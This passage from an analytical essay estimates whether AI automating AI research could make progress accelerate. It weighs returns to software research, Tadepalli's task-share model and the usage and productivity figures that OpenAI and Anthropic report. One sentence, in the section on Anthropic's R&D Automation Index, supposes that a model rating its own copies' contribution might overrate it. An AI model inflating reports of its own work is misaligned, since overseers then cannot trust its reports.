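| Skill | Slightly below the best human researchers | About 6 standard deviations above them |

Greenblatt's figure for skill comes partly from exams on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest two or more standard deviations per tenfold increase. He describes the whole breakdown as speculative. The exams also cover the ordinary human range, which is far below six standard deviations above the best researcher.

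Under the earlier rules with λ = 0.5, the 1,000-fold increase in copies in his breakdown multiplies output by 32, and the higher speed multiplies it by 4. If each standard deviation of skill is worth a factor of 1.5, the increase in skill multiplies output by about 18, so copies would still contribute the most. At λ = 0.3, the contribution from copies falls to a factor of 8, and skill contributes the most. Copies and speed would also contribute much less if experiments were the bottleneck.

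Greenblatt gives two reasons for not using the whole gain to make the model smarter. Some work benefits more from parallel copies than from intelligence, and a company that wants several generations of models in a year needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models. In a later exchange in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, he suggests that effective research labour may grow as the square of algorithmic efficiency, because the same advances that reduce the compute each copy needs also make the copies better. Doubling efficiency would then quadruple effective research labour.

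### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much a company would suffer if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
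| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at such companies today | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has 10 million chip-years. AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so they each get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. They argue that if a reduction in labour slows progress that much, a similar increase should speed it up about as much. They expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. People who expect automated research to bring only a small speed-up have to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where better labour stops helping.

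SlowCorp might lose more than AutomatedCorp gains for several reasons. Parallel work has diminishing returns, which Greenblatt and Lifland allow for by making SlowCorp only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp is 50 times larger. A week may also be too short to start any serious project, a problem that wouldn't arise over 50 years. Finally, companies have adapted their methods to the present balance of people and chips. Similarly, a farm with 100 times less water would grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this adaptation matters much, because the compute behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making people or chips useless.

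A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a more serious objection. Progress may be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that number hasn't grown along with compute. The same issue divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. The smaller model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, a loss he equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this was plausible but doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models.

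The thought experiment changes speed, number and quality together, so it shows the value of abundant labour better than the value of quality. A survey of researchers for AI 2027 comes closer to isolating quality. The answers implied that a laboratory of only top researchers would progress about 2.5 times as fast as a real one, and about 6.25 times as fast as one of only median researchers. At λ = 0.5, matching these gains would take about 6 and 39 times as many researchers, whereas the first formula would put the figures at 2.5 and 6.25. The survey answers are guesses by a few people about human staff, but they suggest that the first formula gives values that are too low for large differences in research ability.

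### Measuring the exchange rate

A laboratory can test a better model on a small scale before it pays to run thousands of copies. It runs groups of 10, 30, 100 and 300 copies of the old and new models on the same problems, with the same deadline and experiment chips. If 30 new copies do as well as 100 old ones, each new copy is worth about 3.3 old ones at that scale. If each new copy costs twice as much to run, the advantage per dollar falls to about 1.7.

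As long as λ is constant, this test can't show which of the two formulas is right, because both predict that the new model is worth a fixed multiple of the old copies. Their predictions differ once adding copies stops helping. If both models level off at the same result, the new model's only advantage is that it reaches that result with fewer copies. If the new model levels off higher, no number of old copies can match its best result, so the improvement can't be valued in copies.

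## Judging whether each improvement pays for the next

When the illustrative laboratory's copies make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, which can look for the next improvement. That improvement will probably be harder to find, because the copies have already made the easiest changes. Progress speeds up only if the extra copies more than make up for the extra difficulty.

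### Why the threshold is 1

Forethought's Eth and Davidson use their toy model, in which every AI writes one paper a month, to show where the threshold lies. They start with one AI and assume that its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how many more papers each further doubling takes:

| Papers per doubling, compared with the last one | Papers | Months |
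|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| 2 times as many | 2, then 4, then 8 | 2 each time |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs, so the break-even point is when the next doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last one. The times in the bottom row add up to no more than eight months, so the example implies infinite progress by then, though real software would reach some limit first.

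The *returns to software research*, r, are the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the table, r is about 0.63 in the top row, 1 in the middle and 1.7 at the bottom.

The equation for research progress, dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β), gives the same threshold. If the laboratory uses every efficiency gain to run more copies, its research effort R is proportional to the level of its software A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when the parallel exponent λ is greater than the idea difficulty β. Here r = λ/β, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

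Suppose that λ = 0.5 and the laboratory's first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 136 months | 37 years |
| 0.83 | 6.4 months | 11.4 months | 7.0 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.7 months | 3.6 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 5.0 months | 1.3 months | 2.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference to how long that takes, although it determines what happens in the very long run.

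A low λ doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1. When research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, the ratio of the two rates gives λ/β but not λ or β separately, so if λ was low in the past, β must have been low too. The loop is in danger if copies have a lower λ than the human researchers in the data. The fits that Chan and colleagues use, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that r is about 1.39. If copies had a λ of 0.5 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall to 0.5 and each doubling would take 42% longer than the last.

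### Estimates from past research

Most estimates of r compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate divides a median improvement of 28% a year across many kinds of algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives r ≈ 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

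Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several published estimates, including those of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from 2025. The last two rows below allow for a fixed stock of hardware:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
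| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Computer chess, the field with the clearest measures of progress and effort, has the lowest estimate. Language models have the highest, and they are closer to what an AI laboratory works on. But in these estimates, as in Chan and colleagues' fits, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra computing power.

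Eth and Davidson's own best guess before correcting for this was 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, show their corrections one at a time:

1. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision.
2. They double it to 2.8, because a laboratory can use more efficient training to build a more capable model.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
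4. They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes possible.
6. They lower it to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

The fourth step looks too small for Davidson and Houlden's model, in which labour and experiment compute each account for half of research effort. If compute had been growing at least as fast as labour, holding it constant should reduce r by at least half, from 4 to 2. The remaining steps would then bring r to about 0.8. They make a smaller correction because the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models hasn't grown much. The disputed choice of which experiments to count is therefore enough to move their central estimate from above 1 to below it.

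They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These forecasts also depend on two other guesses, that progress will initially speed up 2- to 32-fold when AI takes over the research and that software has room to become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. The initial speed-up can make progress very fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software efficiency doubled in the first month and r were 0.7, it would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

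### Copies cannot do tasks that the model cannot do

These estimates count all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, extra copies don't help with a task the model cannot do.

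Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which it needs. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Let L be human labour, X the labour that AI can supply, and w the share of tasks that AI can do. If the laboratory assigns people and copies where they help most, its research capacity is:

R = [w^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

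Here σ measures how easily progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. The formula applies until w reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, people also help with tasks that AI can do, and capacity is L + X.

For the illustrative laboratory, suppose that 1,000 human researchers supply one unit of labour and the 10,000 copies supply ten, so that a copy does as much as one researcher on any task it can do. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, capacity in units of human labour is:

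| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 units of AI labour | 20 units | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 12.9 | 35 |
| 87.5% | 10.9 | 19.2 | 207 |
| 100% | 11 | 21 | No limit |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling the number of copies raises capacity by 11%, from 4.3 to 4.8. A better base model that can also do half of the remaining tasks more than doubles capacity, from 4.3 to 9.0, without any new copies. At λ = 0.5, the extra copies speed up progress by about 6% and the better model by 45%.

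The comparison reverses once AI can do nearly all tasks. At 87.5%, doubling the copies raises capacity by 76%, while automating all the remaining tasks raises it by 1%. Whether a laboratory gains more from extra copies or a more capable model therefore depends on how many tasks AI can already do.

The table also shows why the loop needs copies that are both more efficient and able to do more of the tasks. If the laboratory keeps making its copies more efficient but they can still do only half the tasks, capacity approaches a limit of 5.9, because the 1,000 people have to do the other half. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

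Improving capability alone can't sustain progress, because automating a task doesn't create another copy to do it. As the model learns to do more tasks, the same ten units of AI labour have to cover all of them, and capacity can never exceed 11. A research workforce of fixed size can't keep up as ideas get steadily harder to find, even if it can do every kind of task.

Tadepalli measures this with two returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the "unlimited" column doubles for that same doubling of research. The lower of the two determines the long-run result, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human staff.

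### Measuring the two returns

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli measures both rates in natural logarithms. Efficiency on a fixed task grows at 0.92 a year, a factor of about 2.5, and staff at leading AI companies grows at 0.86 a year, a factor of about 2.4, so the ratio is 1.07.

Capability returns need a measure of how fast AI is taking over research tasks, and no public list of those tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon* instead. This is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The conversion has four steps:

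1. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than it.
2. Weight each task by the hours it takes a person. The share of tasks AI can do is then the share of all research hours that go into tasks shorter than the horizon.
3. Assume that for long tasks the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k = 1.31 from 96 of METR's tasks with measured human times. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 60% of the work that still needs people.
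4. Multiply k by the growth rate of the horizon (1.93 a year) and by the part of that growth that comes from software instead of extra training compute (46%).

The share of work that needs people therefore shrinks at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year, which leaves roughly a third of it after each year. Dividing that rate by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research labour gives capability returns of 3.45.

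All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for them 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different reasonable ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency returns are the lower of the two returns, which was true in 80% of the draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

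The figure of 1.07 also depends on how Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate of 1.17 a year, which is based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli split the other half equally among estimates of 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for training improvements that work at any scale. With equal weights on all four, efficiency growth is 0.79 and the returns fall to 0.92.

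### Do time horizons measure what AI can do?

The conversion from time horizons to task shares is the newest part of Tadepalli's method and probably the weakest. It assumes that whether a model can do a task depends only on the task's length. Cunningham and colleagues cite company test reports in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but had low success rates on complex debugging. A laboratory that counted every 40-hour task as automated would therefore include some tasks that models often fail.

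METR's tasks are also easier to define than most research. They have automatic scoring and clear goals, and need little outside context. Tadepalli reports that they average 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale of task messiness. A model might finish a clean 10-hour task but fail a two-hour task that depends on knowing why an earlier team abandoned an idea.

The estimate of k is fragile too. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. The estimate also depends on where the tail begins, rising from 0.52 for tasks over one hour to 0.73 over two hours and 1.31 over four. If the tail followed a single power law, k should be about the same for all three. The lack of longer tasks could explain part of this rise, because cutting off the tail makes very long tasks look rare.

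With k = 0.52 and the other inputs unchanged, capability returns are about 1.4, which is above 1. Returns fall to about 0.5 if tasks also cannot replace one another (σ = 0). Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. The median capability return in the simulations is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.

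Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in METR's measured tasks. The fitted curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do about 88% of all research, measured in hours. A laboratory can directly check this conversion from horizon to share of research. If its staff still spend half their old working hours on tasks they can't hand over to such a model, the curve is wrong for its research.

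### The compute that the model leaves out

Tadepalli counts only inference compute. The model omits experiment compute, as well as the compute and time the laboratory needs to train each new base model.

When the compute for experiments that Ho and Whitfill discuss counts as a research input alongside labour, Tadepalli estimates that research inputs grow at a rate of 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The estimated returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80 for efficiency and to about 2.6 for capability, so efficiency still has the lower returns. But lower estimates of past returns are only part of the problem, because with a fixed number of chips, more copies would still have to share the same experiments.

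Training compute could be an even tighter limit. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every scale. The rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and a laboratory with fixed training compute can't keep making its runs larger. Efficiency returns based on the 2.6-fold gain alone would be about 0.1.

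That is almost certainly too pessimistic, since a laboratory could still find improvements that work best at its present scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until training compute grows. No one has shown that AI works this way, but most estimates of r rest on the opposite assumption, that a better algorithm is always worth the same multiple of training compute.

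Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a 10-fold gain left for a better model. This avoids a permanent limit, but the part of each gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable.

### A temporary acceleration

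Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, and progress can speed up for a while even if they aren't met. In the illustrative laboratory, suppose AI can do half the tasks and both returns have their baseline values. Over three successive doublings of cumulative research, capacity rises from 4.3 to about 16, then 41, then 91. Growth would stay steady if capacity doubled each time. Capacity more than doubles at each step, so growth speeds up, but by less each time.

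If efficiency returns are 0.8 and capability returns remain at 3.45, capacity rises 3.4-fold in the first doubling, 2.1-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third. Progress accelerates over the first two doublings and then begins to slow. People watching the laboratory during the first doubling would probably have trouble telling this case from a lasting acceleration, because most of the early gain comes from automating tasks that had been limiting progress.

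Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and give another cause. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, overall efficiency only doubles. They add that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of its potential, research can improve it at most twofold.

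### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating which tasks AI can do. They ask how much more research a laboratory gets from a slightly better model, and multiply three quantities:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks
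- the rise in ECI when algorithmic efficiency grows, about 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm

The product must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this measure it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

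To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. They assume that the gain came from a rise of 16 ECI points, which works out to about 9% per point. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so at this rate it raises research effort by about 48%, less than the required doubling.

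They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as they acknowledge. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need three and a half to seven times as much to sustain itself. But the latest few points could have had a much larger effect than the average over all 16.

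A different estimate of efficiency growth could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they also list an estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year. If efficiency grows that fast and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than staff numbers.

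Naam is more pessimistic, estimating a five- to tenfold shortfall. In the units of Cunningham and colleagues, that would mean a gain of about 1.5% to 3% per ECI point. The lower survey results are close to this range, so much of the gap between the two estimates could be due to how much people believe AI speeds up their work.

### The assumptions that divide the estimates

According to Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That figure describes what extra labour would do if AI could supply it, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how much effective labour a better model supplies today. Even if better models supply too little labour to sustain the loop now, it could still become explosive after full automation, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

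Eth and Davidson, like Davidson and Houlden, assume full automation from the start. Their human-only share is therefore zero, which removes Tadepalli's capability condition and leaves a single r. Tadepalli never lets the human-only share reach zero, and accepts that the model is unsuited to fully automated research. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task only as more efficient labour on that task, so an AI with far better research taste than any person could make progress faster than the model allows.

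Naam disagrees with the others mainly about what happens with very large numbers of copies. If gains flatten as he expects, an r estimated from human research would be too high for millions of copies. If Trammell is right that a laboratory's ability to organise research must also keep growing, r would be lower for a similar reason.

How compute is treated matters for all of these positions. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a wider loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. With this loop, a company can accelerate even when its software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, but only as fast as it can get chips and power.

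### Tracking the loop in the laboratory

The illustrative laboratory can start by finding out how much of its research still needs people. If about half does, a more capable base model is worth more than more efficient copies under Tadepalli's formula. If less than a tenth does, efficiency matters more, because the ten units of AI labour are already close to their limit of 11.

The laboratory can then measure how long successive improvements take on a fixed set of chips. If the first halving of compute per task takes six months with 10,000 copies and the second takes five months with 20,000, the extra copies have more than made up for the extra difficulty. The laboratory has to keep the tasks, the standard of quality and the experiment compute the same, or it will credit the copies with gains that had other causes.

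One such comparison is unlikely to settle whether r is above 1. At λ = 0.5, the second doubling takes 6.4 months if r is 0.83 and 5.7 months if r is 1.2. A single lucky discovery could easily account for that difference of about three weeks.

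## Checking the estimate against what laboratories report

At λ = 0.5, doubling the illustrative laboratory's copies should make its research about 41% faster if experiment compute doubles too, and perhaps 19% faster if it doesn't. We can compare estimates like this with some figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their own researchers use AI. But most of those figures measure the amount of work the copies do rather than how much they discover, which is what we are estimating.

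### From activity to results

| Measure | What a laboratory counts | How it can rise without better research |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that copies read and write | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts |
| Code | Changes that engineers merge | Wordier code, smaller changes |
| Experiments | Runs that copies or people start | Duplicate or uninformative runs |
| Accepted findings | Results that others confirm and use | Lower standards |
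| Rate of model progress | Capability gained per year | More training compute |

The laboratory should test the estimate against the rate at which its models improve or against accepted findings, meaning results that someone other than the copies has confirmed and used. Tokens, code and experiments are not enough for this test because they can all increase without any new discovery.

Suppose a laboratory accepts 10 findings a month with 10,000 copies. If 20,000 copies raise this to 14 a month, the laboratory needs about six months of records before the change and six months after it to distinguish the gain from luck. If the true gain is only 19%, it needs about two years of records before the change and two years after.

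Outsiders have even less evidence. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

### Tokens, code and experiments

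OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and support staff. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median in late March at $14 a day, so it rose about 40-fold in under five months. Some of that rise may reflect a more expensive model. The steepest part began in late July, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra.

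Naam reads OpenAI's charts as showing that tokens per researcher grew by a factor of 124, but experiments by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but also that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

These two numbers give an exponent of about 0.1, which is weak evidence about λ because people were doing nearly all the work at the start. If agents contributed 0.5% of the work and then did 124 times as much, total work would rise about 1.6-fold even without diminishing returns.

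*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed records from a business-software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code) between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

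Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate fell to a 1.46-fold increase. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Over the last nine months of the study, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold while pull requests rose 1.7-fold.

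Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked the work through to finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A laboratory that judged its copies by coding activity alone could greatly overestimate their contribution.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this means for research. If a line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output in every model he tried.

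As a rough illustration, if output rises as the cube root of the amount of code because coding is only a third of the job, then eight times the code gives only twice the output. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. In an internal study by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. METR reviewed a different Anthropic survey in May 2026 and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

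### How much help the copies still need

OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. This measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. It included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would need. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4- to 8-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Naam reads the chart as showing 86% unaided success on tasks under 15 minutes, and estimates that the rate falls to 80% at about 15 minutes. He would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach about four hours, 16 times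 as long, based on a rule of thumb that converts general capability scores into METR's time horizons.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, as Naam accepts, and a researcher who is watching may redirect an agent that would have succeeded anyway. But tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier than the rest of a researcher's work. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July, whereas Naam finds that July's unaided results were close to the average for the whole period. Both could be right if agents became better at finishing tasks with help.

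Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the division of work differently, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

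The company used its own models to make these ratings, which Mint reports were based on Slack messages and other internal records. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company wants other laboratories to be able to reproduce the index and third parties to validate it. Both would help, because a model might overrate what its own copies contributed.

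Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure research output, because Claude could lead every task while the company made discoveries at the same rate as before. The index is more useful for estimating the share of tasks that AI can do, which sets a ceiling on research capacity in Tadepalli's formula. That ceiling depends heavily on which level counts as AI doing a task. Unlimited copies would raise research capacity about 2.2-fold if they can take over only the 26% of tasks that Claude leads, and about 370-fold if they can take over 90%. The lower figure seems much closer to the present, since Claude still needs supervision at AL4 and close direction at AL3.

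### Findings that experts accept

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could produce a finding that specialists would accept. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle. They gave each question to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent, which could start subagents and had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate GPU credits.

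The original authors then graded the agents' two papers on NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The engineering was good. The agents repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without technical help, apart from one software bug that people had to fix. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests.

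One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in either agent's own review rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents also left more than half of their inference budgets unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved these papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions had similar problems, which makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused them.

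Agents look much better when a program can score their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small models. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic. A team could work for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and its score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed across several safety tests.

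For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents would have cost roughly $130 in inference by then, compared with up to $1,200 in pay for one human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

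The human researchers, however, could not test and revise their ideas, and they had only about four for each fault, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if the scores for all the ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the best of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. I think it is good evidence that agents can easily search through many ideas where scoring is automatic, but weak evidence that any one agent has better ideas than a person.

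Together with the rejected papers, this suggests that the laboratory should make one estimate for work that can be scored reliably and a much lower one for work where someone has to decide what counts as an answer.

### The rate of model progress

Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress that it can attribute to AI. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate that each researcher's output more than doubled, because if labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ = 1, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by at most 41%.

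General capability scores don't show a large acceleration across the industry either. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score on its capabilities index grew about 14 points a year from September 2024, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Estimates over shorter periods can show much faster growth. If the trend in Anthropic's scores for its own models changes at Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, growth seems to rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but the higher rate is based on only a couple of months of data.

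We can check whether an effect from OpenAI's agents should already be visible. If an agent-hour were worth a researcher's hour, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday would multiply research effort by 4.1. At λ = 0.5, with experiment compute growing in step, software progress would double. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms currently account for about 7 of the roughly 14 points the index gains each year, so doubling their progress would raise the yearly gain to about 21 points. Over three months, the difference would be less than two points.

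Before June, agents at OpenAI were still running for fewer total hours than people were working, so it is too early for the index to confirm or rule out even this generous estimate. Measures of algorithmic progress alone would be more sensitive because they exclude the effect of larger training runs. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory could track a similar figure for its newest models every month.

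### Four explanations for the gap

*Low-value work* is probably part of it. In Anthropic's internal study, 27% of the work staff did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as optional dashboards and exploratory projects. Even if all of that work were worthless, excluding it would reduce measured output by only about a quarter. The lack of a rise in downloads is stronger evidence that much of the extra software had little value to users.

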